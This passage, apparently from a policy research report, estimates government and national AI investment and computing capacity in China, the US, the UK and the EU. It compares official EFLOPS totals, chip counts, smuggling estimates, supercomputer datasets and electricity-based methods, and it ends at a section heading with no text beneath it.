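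Bank of America's estimate of company spending, 172 billion yuan, looks too low. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports an estimate from the bank UBS that leading internet companies would invest about 400 billion yuan in 2025, more than twice as much. The UBS estimate covers all their capital spending, including warehouses and offices. Using it in place of the 172 billion would still cut the government's share to between 43 and 48 percent, even if the estimate of 400 billion yuan for government spending is left unchanged.

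Researchers at Renmin University estimated that the big technology companies and the three telecom operators would together invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. This fits the UBS figure fairly well, since it leaves about 90 billion yuan for the operators. The Renmin estimate treats the state-owned operators as companies, and classifying them as part of the state would change the split between government and company spending. The estimates put China's AI investment in the hundreds of billions of yuan, but they are too inconsistent to show how much of it was public money.

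### Whether state-owned companies count as government

The argument for counting state-owned companies is that the state can direct what they do. Colvin and colleagues acknowledge that these companies have incentives to put government policy ahead of profit. The draft data centre plan would give China Mobile and China Telecom a national task and much of the money to carry it out. According to Wang, state-owned investors also supplied 82 percent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024, so leaving them out would miss most of the state's support for young companies.

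However, ownership does not show who made a particular decision. The telecom operators' revenues were almost flat in 2025, and a private company in that position might also have moved money from phone networks to computing. Colvin and colleagues left these companies out of their count for this reason. Partial ownership makes it even harder to assign a government share. The camera maker Hikvision is 36 percent owned by a subsidiary of a state electronics group, and an analyst could make a case for counting all of its AI spending, 36 percent of it or none.

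A test based on government influence would also count Chinese private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as part of the state, because they face strong political pressure. The same test would have to apply to the United States, where companies respond to government contracts and export rules, and where Fortune notes that the government has begun to buy stakes in some semiconductor and minerals companies. Trivium China puts the 2026 capital spending of the biggest US cloud companies at $760 billion. Counting Chinese companies because they could serve the state, but leaving out American ones, will make China's state effort look larger than it is.

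The choice matters more than most errors in the underlying data. This table combines the range for state-backed funds with company plans and forecasts for 2026. It leaves out research grants, military purchases and subsidies.

| What counts as government | Amount added per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments by state-backed funds | $5bn–15bn | $5bn–15bn |
| Computing investment by the three state telecom operators | $11bn | $16bn–26bn |
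| Capital spending by the top private internet companies | $70bn | $86bn–96bn |

The last amount is Goldman Sachs's forecast of more than $70 billion. The rows may overlap slightly, because state companies also put money into the funds.

The first row is already a high figure for comparing government budgets, because it includes money from state banks and companies. The second row is better for estimating what the Chinese state could direct towards AI in the near term, because the government controls the telecom operators and has a specific role for them. The third row is useful only for comparing the two countries' whole AI industries, which means counting American companies too.

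## Computing totals that governments publish

China publishes a national total for AI computing power, and the US does not. A count of machines avoids some of the double counting that affects funds and bonds. But China's total includes ministries, state telecom operators and private companies such as Alibaba, so it measures the whole country's computing power rather than the part its government controls.

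### China's official total

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms, and the National Data Bureau, which plans the country's data infrastructure, both publish figures for "intelligent computing", the official term for capacity designed for AI. The last column shows each total as an equivalent number of H100s, based on the chip's FP16 speed.

| Date | EFLOPS | Who gave the figure | H100-equivalents |
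|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | Ministry | 0.76m |
| June 2025 | 788 | Ministry | 0.80m |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | Ministry and bureau | 1.61m |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Ministry | 1.90m |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Ministry | 2.21m |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | Head of a state data institute | 2.43m |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | Bureau | 2.48m |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | Ministry | 9.91m |

State media reported each of the main figures. Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025) gives the ministry's total for June 2025, and Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of that year. A vice minister announced the March 2026 figure at a press conference, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185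 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the June 2026 figure, and 高 and 向 (2026) reported the July figure for Xinhua in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*.

China almost certainly added less computing power in July 2026 than the 265 EFLOPS, or 12 percent, that these headlines suggest. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the data institute as putting the June total at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), 10 percent above the ministry's figure for the same date. The institute's figure is consistent with the bureau's July total, and would put the real increase that month at about 50 EFLOPS. The ministry's and the bureau's totals agreed at the end of 2025, so the two have apparently counted differently since then, and a growth rate should use figures from only one of them.

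### From EFLOPS to H100s

Converting a computing total to H100s depends on the number format. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the June 2025 total FP16, and 新华社 (2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language service, does the same for June 2026. An H100 performs about 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 0.989 PFLOPS. Dividing the March 2026 total of 1,882 EFLOPS (1,882,000 PFLOPS) by 0.989 gives about 1.9 million H100s.

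Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, for models in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most models do not have this pattern. If Chinese operators reported sparse speeds, the 1,882 EFLOPS would amount to 941 in ordinary use, the equivalent of about 950,000 H100s.

The correct figure is unlikely to be as low as half the official total, because every chip in the total would need to have a doubled rating. If Chinese-made chips supplied half of the real capacity and their makers quoted only ordinary speeds, the total would be 50% too high, and the correct figure would be about 1.27 million H100s. The ministry has not explained which ratings it uses, but Zakaria's independent chip count in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* comes to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, which suggests that the official total mostly uses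 ordinary ratings.

### Whether the jump in late 2025 was construction

The official total rose by 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025, by 802 in the following six months, and by about 300 in each of the next two quarters. The ministry has published no revision that would explain the unusually large increase in the second half of 2025.

The series had already changed once. At the end of 2024 the ministry put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS, and three months later at 748, a rise too fast to come from new construction. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur, whose report 谷 covered, estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024, so most of the 748 must have existed before the ministry's figure changed. The ministry most likely switched from FP32, a longer number format that AI chips process much more slowly, to FP16. A time series that spans the change will show a false eightfold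 increase in computing power.

The June and December 2025 totals are both in FP16, so a change of format cannot explain the later jump. Rack counts offer a rough check on whether the increase was physically possible. China had 10.85 million standard racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in June 2025, according to Gu, and 13.73 million in December, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Chinese statistics count 2.5 kilowatts as one standard rack, so the new racks could supply about 7.2 gigawatts. The extra 802 EFLOPS equal the output of roughly 810,000 H100s. Chinese chips are less efficient, but even a generous allowance of 4 kilowatts per H100 equivalent brings the power needed to only 3.2 gigawatts. The new racks could therefore have supported the reported increase, though this does not show that the chips were installed.

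The national increase is harder to reconcile with estimates of spending. China Daily (2026) reports that computing power in the south-western province of Guizhou nearly tripled in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90 percent of it for AI, and that investment in computing facilities exceeded 22 billion yuan. That is about 0.22 billion yuan ($31 million) for each added EFLOPS. At this price the national increase would have cost 176 billion yuan, which is affordable compared with the 490 billion yuan that Renmin University researchers expected large technology companies and telecom operators to invest in AI that year. But Guizhou's investment figure may exclude chips owned by tenants. IDC and Inspur forecast a $25.9 billion market and 312 EFLOPS of growth for 2025, or $83 million per EFLOPS. At that price, the six-month national increase would have cost $67 billion, about as much as the Renmin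 estimate for the whole year.

Some of the 802 EFLOPS was therefore probably capacity that existed in June 2025 but that officials had not yet counted. The National Data Bureau started running a national monitoring platform that year, which may have helped officials find missing centres. The totals since December look more reliable than the one they replaced, because Zakaria's count supports them. The published growth rate is less reliable. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026, but that compares 2,185 EFLOPS with the earlier total of 788, which was probably too low. If the true starting point was 1,100 EFLOPS, for example, capacity roughly doubled.

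### The 2030 target and the 3.8 trillion yuan

In September 2026 the ministry published a five-year plan for the information and communications industry, with a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. Reaching it from 1,590 EFLOPS requires growth of about 44 percent a year, far below the reported 177 percent. The target is more demanding in absolute terms, because China would have to add about 420 EFLOPS every quarter from mid-2026, compared with about 300 in each of the first two quarters of that year. 央视新闻's *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026), a summary from state television, describes plans for clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips and a stronger push to use Chinese-made ones.

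The same plan puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) from 2026 to 2030, only slightly more than the 3.7 trillion yuan it gives for the previous five years. This is not an AI budget, since 崔 (2026), in *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*, lists communications networks and satellites alongside computing as infrastructure. If the computing target is serious, much of the money will have to move from phone networks to data centres, as is already happening in the state telecom companies' budgets. At Guizhou's cost per EFLOPS, adding the planned 8,210 EFLOPS would cost about 1.8 trillion yuan, almost half of the total, though prices should fall.

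The 3.8 trillion yuan is also less than the 4 trillion that China's planning agency expects for computing alone, perhaps because the ministry counts only the industry it regulates. Companies will supply much of both sums, so neither is a usable estimate of public spending.

### The "dark compute" reports

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared the 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article, reprinted in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), describes a possible "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than China's public reports suggest. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that Chinese machines in the ranking total about 0.3 EFLOPS. But the 1,882 EFLOPS figure was also public, since a vice minister had just announced it at a press conference.

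Most of the ratio comes from a difference in measurement. The Top500 measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations in FP64, while the Chinese total adds up chips' rated speeds in FP16. The article acknowledges this and estimates that the Chinese total would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, still about 400 to 700 times the public figure.

Even that adjustment is too generous, because it assumes that chips are 8 to 16 times slower in FP64. That is about right for an H100, but many AI chips in China slow down far more. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers under US export rules, performs about 148 trillion operations a second in FP16 and only about 1 trillion in FP64. The 1.5 million H20s in Zakaria's count would supply about 220 EFLOPS in FP16 and 1.5 in FP64.

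The rest of the gap comes from which machines are entered in the Top500. Entry is voluntary, and a commercial data centre that rents its chips to hundreds of customers has little reason to stop work and run the test. China has also largely stopped submitting its best machines. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, attributed this to geopolitical tension and US export controls, and thought it likely that China was building more of the world's fastest supercomputers than the list showed. This hidden capacity consists of particular scientific and military machines, and the 6,000-fold ratio doesn't measure its size. In June 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) described one of these machines, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen.

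Britain's Isambard-AI shows how widely measures of computing power can differ even when nobody is hiding anything. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. It scored 0.22 EFLOPS in the Top500, its chips have a combined FP16 speed of 5.4 EFLOPS, and its operators advertise 21 EFLOPS of "AI performance", based on 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Under the method behind the dark compute story, 99 percent of its computing power would count as dark.

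### Who owns the machines

Neither the ministry nor the bureau publishes the total by owner, though the bureau seems to collect much of the data needed to do so. Its rules for an annual survey, 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), include separate forms for central state-owned companies, banks, national laboratories and other businesses, each with a line for computing power.

The survey shows what Chinese officials ask for, though it may not be the source of the national total and, because it is annual, cannot be the only source of quarterly figures. Organisations report their own capacity in TFLOPS (millionths of an EFLOPS), adding ordinary processors and AI chips together. The survey does not specify a number format, so a respondent could give an FP32 or FP16 figure and believe it had followed the rules. Laboratories report the computing power they have built and the power they rent on separate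 lines, and adding the two would count a rented machine twice if its owner also reported it.

The survey probably leaves out military computing, because its rules list no military units among the respondents. However, the rules require secret arms companies to answer under their public names, so the survey may include some of those companies' machines without showing what they are used for.

The monitoring platform's figures are a better guide to how much computing power the central government could direct. 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported that at the end of 2025 the platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS, but its operators could assign work to only 96. Those 96 EFLOPS are 6 percent of the national total, or about 97,000 H100-equivalents. By July 2026 the monitored part had grown to 1,450 EFLOPS, 59 percent of the bureau's total. The bureau's announcement gave no new figure for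 the part to which operators could assign work.

### How many of the machines are working

Xinhua's report on the June 2026 total also gives an overall "utilization rate" of 71.4 percent for computing facilities. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026), a longer account of the same briefing, makes clear that the rate is for racks. It therefore doesn't show how many of China's AI chips were busy, because a rack full of idle chips can count as used and the rate covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

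No one outside the government seems to have measured how busy the chips are. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino assumed that 10 to 30 percent of all the AI chips China has acquired are working at any one time, and that chips already serving users are busy 55 percent of the time. Corvino chose these rates after talking with experts and reading other estimates. The lower range is a share of all chips, including those in transit and in clusters between training runs. At a rate of 20 percent, about 440,000 H100-equivalents of the June total would be at work, while misreading the rack figure would give almost 1.6 million.

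Official sources admit that some AI computing centres lack work. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the ministry's think tank, 中国信息通信研究院, found that loads varied widely between centres and singled out those led by local governments or state-owned platforms. A 2022 edition of the think tank's computing index, translated by CSET (2022), had already noted limited demand in central and western provinces. According to Tao, the central government encouraged building moderately ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities were developing AI centres by late 2025. The think tank's chief engineer told a conference in September 2026 that attention had shifted from building facilities to whether companies could find and use them.

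This evidence shows that publicly led centres are underused, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much. These are the centres that most clearly belong to the state, so if they are used less than Alibaba's, the government's share of useful computing is smaller than its share of the chips.

Connections between centres are another limit. Training a large AI model usually requires many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so 100 centres with 1,000 chips each are a poor substitute for one with 100,000. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, ten more than six months earlier. By Zakaria's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B, a common Chinese chip, is about a third as fast as an H100, so the smallest of these facilities might equal only 3,400 H100s. In its plan for linking computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, the government expects standard connections between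 public facilities to be largely in place only by 2028. Such links help send separate jobs to idle machines, but they would not turn scattered centres into one fast training cluster.

### What the US discloses

The US government has no national total to publish because most American AI computing belongs to private companies, which use different measures, and no agency adds it up. The Energy Department and its European counterparts do disclose the chips in their largest supercomputers, so an analyst can estimate the size of each of these machines from the chipmakers' FP16 ratings.

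| Public machine | AI chips | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | 44,544 AMD | 44,000 |
| Aurora, US | 63,744 Intel | Up to 54,000 |
| Frontier, US | About 38,000 AMD | 15,000 |
| Solstice and Equinox, US (announced in October 2025) | 110,000 Nvidia | 250,000–280,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany and EU | About 24,000 Nvidia | 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia | 5,400 |

El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together equal at most about 113,000 H100s, or 5 percent of China's June 2026 total. This comparison doesn't show which government has more computing power, because the American figure covers three public machines and the Chinese figure covers a whole country. The American figure also overstates the machines' use for AI, since the laboratories built them largely for scientific simulation in FP64 and El Capitan is used mainly to model nuclear weapons.

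Solstice and Equinox, the machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, are much larger and designed for AI. Nvidia advertised a combined 2,200 EFLOPS for them, almost exactly the official total for all of China in June 2026, but the two figures use different measures. Nvidia's figure works out at 20 PFLOPS per chip, which is a sparse speed for 4-bit numbers. In ordinary FP16, the two machines would have about 250 to 275 EFLOPS, around an eighth of the Chinese total, which is still remarkable for one laboratory.

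The combined computing power of these machines is a minimum for the federal government. The table leaves out smaller research systems, whatever the intelligence agencies run in secret, and the cloud capacity that agencies rent. It also leaves out the infrastructure for which the Pentagon requested $46 billion, because Congress had not provided the money by September 2026. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to identify federal computing resources available for AI-driven science, including those of industry partners, but the order did not call for a public total.

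### The UK and the EU

The UK publishes a target for public computing alone. It plans to expand its AI Research Resource, a group of machines that researchers can apply to use, twentyfold to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. The starting point of about 21 is Isambard-AI's advertised figure, so the target equals roughly 106,000 H100s, or 105 EFLOPS in FP16. China's target for the same year is 9,800 EFLOPS, which looks 23 times larger than the British one but is 93 times larger when both are measured in FP16. China's target, unlike the British one, includes private companies.

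In the EU, a joint body called EuroHPC buys supercomputers together with national governments. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The EU's share of the machine's time depends on its share of the cost, so an analyst should credit about 12,000 of JUPITER's 24,000 chips to the EU and the rest to Germany. Listing the whole machine under both would count it twice, which is easy to do because both governments describe JUPITER as theirs.

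### When a company owns the machine

Ownership is less clear for the newest American public supercomputers. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. An official told Reuters that the department would host the machines, the companies would supply them and pay the capital costs, and both sides would share the computing power. The department is working in a similar way with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on the Argonne machines.

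Suppose a company installs 100,000 chips at a government laboratory and gives the government 40 percent of the computing time. A list of public assets should include none of the chips, because the government doesn't own them. An estimate of how much work the government can do under the contract should count the equivalent of 40,000 chips. The full 100,000 on government land is useful only for asking what the government might take over in an emergency.

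Ordinary cloud rental also has to be averaged over the year, because a rented chip counts toward an agency's total only while the agency is renting it. An agency that rents 12,000 chips for one month a year has 1,000 on average. During that month, it can run a much larger job than an agency that owns 1,000 chips, but it has no chips for the rest of the year. The cloud company will include all 12,000 in its own total, so adding the agency's capacity to a national figure that already includes the company's chips would count that capacity twice.

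At the end of 2025, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the country. The state could dispatch about 97,000 through its platform, and how much it owned is unknown. Reports of Chinese state computing power usually quote the national total. That total is defensible as a measure of what Beijing could commandeer, but then, as with company spending, the American figure would have to include private companies too, since a 1950 law lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

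## Measuring computing power from outside: chips, sites and electricity

Outsiders can estimate a country's AI computing power without relying on its government by counting the chips it has acquired, counting its data centres, or working back from the electricity those data centres use. Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The three methods have different weaknesses, though they overlap a little because Epoch AI uses what it learns about data centres to help work out who owns the chips.

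### Counting chips

Few companies publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts estimate the numbers from financial reports and industry sources. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the number of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at 147,645 for the first quarter of 2022. The estimate's range is 113,423 to 191,482, or 23 percent below to 30 percent above the central figure.

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that chips take about three months to install, which leaves 16 million in operation. A count of chips sold therefore overstates working capacity, especially when purchases are growing fast.

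For China, the count has to include chips bought legally abroad, chips smuggled in against US export controls and chips made at home. Zakaria estimated all three, along with the capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
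| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| All chips inside China | 1.8m | 1.1m–3.0m |
| Rented abroad | 1.0m | 0.6m–1.8m |
| Total | 2.8m | 1.8m–4.8m |

Zakaria seems to have calculated the range for the total by adding up the low ends and the high ends separately. That makes it too wide, because errors in separate estimates usually cancel out in part. The range for chips inside China is also too wide, because it was calculated the same way from Zakaria's figures.

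The count does not subtract chips that have failed. If 5 percent had failed, the total inside China would fall by about 90,000, which is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling. The conversion to H100-equivalents could matter more. Nvidia's H20 makes up almost half of the legal imports in the table, with each chip counted as 15 percent of an H100, but Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users. Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and the count uses their rated speed, which they may not reach in practice.

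Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, but such close agreement must be partly luck, because Corvino's range for the share of chips working at any one time is wide enough to change the answer threefold.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to account for allegations that may be wrong, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers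 in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, and comes to about 700,000.

The first estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100,000 H100-equivalents in proven cases, the true total would be 125,000 if 80 percent is discovered and 1 million if 10 percent is. The evidence also comes mostly from two alleged cases, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000.

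Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 23 percent higher than Zakaria's. Its estimate of their combined computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, is 47 percent higher because Epoch AI also assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newest models.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest alleged smuggling case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because some of the servers may contain no AI chips and countries often record goods in transit differently.

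Tracing individual shipments gives a much smaller total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. That is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. Documented shipments are good evidence that smuggling happens, but they are almost useless for estimating how much of it there is.

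### Whether the chip count matches China's official total

China's official total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's count for chips inside China is 1.8 million, or 2.0 million including Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. If a fifth of those chips were not yet running, as Epoch AI assumes worldwide, 1.5 million to 1.6 million would be running. The official figure is at the top of that range.

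The match is reassuring because Zakaria probably made the count without knowing the official figure. A reader pointed out the figure in a comment after the article appeared and asked whether it changed the estimate.

However, nobody outside the government seems to know whether the official total includes smuggled chips, which their owners may not have reported. Without them, Zakaria's count falls to about 1.4 million, of which 1.1 million would be running, and the official total would be almost 50 percent too high. Operators could have caused a gap that large by overstating their chips' speeds. The chip count therefore supports the official total only to within about 50 percent.

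### Counting the largest computers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counted machines instead of chips. They searched company announcements, the Top500 ranking, existing lists and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, then looked up each machine's chips, owner and location. They included machines that, when they began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. They found 501 that started between 2019 and early 2025, and another 225 from before 2019.

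The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single large machine could noticeably change the distribution.

In March 2025, the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China 15 percent, a fivefold lead measured in 16-bit arithmetic. In H100-equivalents, which Pilz and colleagues based on the shortest number format each chip supports, the US had 850,000 and China 110,000, a lead of almost eight to one. The US lead is probably larger in H100-equivalents because more of the Chinese machines use chips that cannot work with 8-bit numbers.

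The dataset can also be used to check China's official total for early 2025. The Chinese machines in it had a combined 190 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. If they made up 10 to 20 percent of the country's capacity, China had 950 to 1,900 EFLOPS, but the ministry's figure was 748. The two would agree if the dataset covered about 25 percent of Chinese capacity, which is possible. If it covered less, the official total was too low, which fits the evidence that officials later found computing centres they had missed.

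### Public and private owners

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The true public share is probably lower, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* puts growth at 1.8 times a year for public machines and 2.7 times for private ones. If those rates continued, the public share would have fallen to about 11 percent by early 2026.

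This split is more useful for the US than for China. Pilz and colleagues count a machine as private if a company owns it, unless a government supplied more than a quarter of the money. By that rule, a data centre that the state-owned company China Mobile built from its own revenue is private.

Chip counts have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But all of them except Meta rent out much of what they own. If a US intelligence agency rents chips from Amazon, those chips count toward Amazon's total. The data for China is even less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese buyers into one category, which does not separate state bodies from companies such as Alibaba.

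Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, a third of the share that Pilz and colleagues found. Most of the difference could come from what each counts as Chinese. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give Epoch AI's underlying figures as 1.12 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. This table adds the sources that Epoch AI leaves out, using its own estimate for smuggling and Zakaria's for the rest:

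| What counts as Chinese | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.1m | 5.5% |
| With smuggled chips added | 1.8m | 9% |
| With smaller Chinese chipmakers added | 2.0m | 10% |
| With capacity rented abroad added | 3.0m | 15% |

The last row matches the 15 percent in the supercomputer dataset only by coincidence, since Pilz and colleagues counted machines located in China. About 10 percent is the best figure for computing power inside the country. The last row's 15 percent is better for judging what Chinese companies can use, but the state may have little control over machines in Malaysia or the US.

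### Using permits and satellite images

Epoch AI now also tracks individual data centres using building permits and satellite images. A permit shows what a company is allowed to build, and an image can show whether it has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own and that images provide an independent check.

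Coverage has improved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power in September 2026, at just 86 sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI used the database to examine a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Estimates for individual sites are much better than a national total for judging whether a country can train a very large model, because they show how much computing power is in one place.

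### How much of China's planned capacity was built

The widest public survey of Chinese sites is Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by an intelligence company and a US non-profit that works on technology competition. Its best-known figures are more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024 and more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity. The first figure came from an analyst at a Chinese research centre linked to the industry ministry. Strider itself found 207 sites:

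| Status in early 2025 | Sites | Sites with a known capacity | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 106 | 94 | Over 350 EFLOPS |
| Announced | 101 | 74 | Over 395 EFLOPS |

So at most a little under half of the 750 EFLOPS existed when Strider did the survey. The true share was probably much lower, because Strider counted a site as operational once any part of it was running, and recorded the largest capacity planned for it. Strider expected many of the sites to take five to ten years to reach full size. If the operational sites had on average built half of their planned capacity, about 175 EFLOPS would have been in place, less than a quarter of the 750.

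No one seems to have published a follow-up on the 101 announced sites. China's official total rose by more than 1,400 EFLOPS between March 2025 and June 2026, enough to include all 395 EFLOPS of announced capacity. But the increase could equally have come from other data centres, so it does not show how many of these projects went ahead.

The survey's 750 EFLOPS is almost identical to the official total of 748 for March 2025, but this does not confirm either figure, because they measure different things. The official total covers existing capacity in FP16, while the survey's includes unbuilt sites and mixes number formats, because Strider often could not tell which format a site had used. The operational sites in the survey add up to less than half of the official total, so it must have missed a lot of existing capacity. One likely reason is that Strider looked for sites described in Chinese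 as "intelligence computing" or "supercomputing" centres, and a large company's ordinary cloud data centre may not use either name.

Most of the sites were small. The operational ones averaged 3.7 EFLOPS, equal to about 3,800 H100s if the figures are in FP16. By comparison, xAI's first Colossus data centre had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

Strider also identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, of which 228 were companies. Some of these companies are state-owned, including two that set up the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center with Huawei at a cost of about $1.5 billion. When Strider added parent companies, the list grew to 856 organisations, 88 of which had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US restrictions. A tie could be as slight as registering as a PLA supplier, so 88 is not a count of military data centres.

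### From electricity to chips

Suppose a permit shows that a data centre can draw 100 megawatts. If cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to what the computers use, the computers get about 83 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. At that rate, 83 megawatts could power about 64,000 H100s. The estimate rises to about 70,000 if overhead is 10 percent and falls to about 55,000 if it is 40 percent.

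The type of chip makes a bigger difference than the overhead. Each example divides the electrical power of a real machine or company by its computing power, then applies the result to a 100-megawatt site. The last row uses the generous allowance for Chinese chips from the earlier check on China's official total.

| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 100 MW |
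|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing in 2025 | 1.1 | 89,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| Frontier, a US government machine from 2022 | 2.7 | 36,000 |
| Chinese chips, generous allowance | 4.0 | 25,000 |

The OpenAI row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which puts the company at 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who knows that a site has recent Nvidia chips can therefore estimate its computing power to within perhaps 20 or 30 percent. If the analyst doesn't know which chips the site has, the estimate ranges from 25,000 to 89,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts.

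All these figures assume the site is full. A half-empty building with a 100-megawatt connection has half as many chips as a full one, so a permit gives an upper limit. Cooling equipment gives another upper limit, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that the site has to remove. If a satellite image shows 50 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, the site can run at about 100 megawatts, or less if some units are spares.

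Some published power figures leave out overhead such as servers and cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, which works out at about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 alone draws roughly that much, so the figure probably excludes the overhead. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site would hold 150,000 chips, more than twice the estimate for H100s.

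Electricity is much less useful for estimating a whole country's computing power. China's official total for AI computing power at the end of 2025 would need 2.4 to 6.4 gigawatts, at 1.5 to 4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is 8 to 21 percent of the 30 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Goldman Sachs expected China to have that year. Most of the rest serves ordinary computing, so the 30-gigawatt figure would also be consistent with an AI total half or twice as large.

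### The chance of detecting a secret state project

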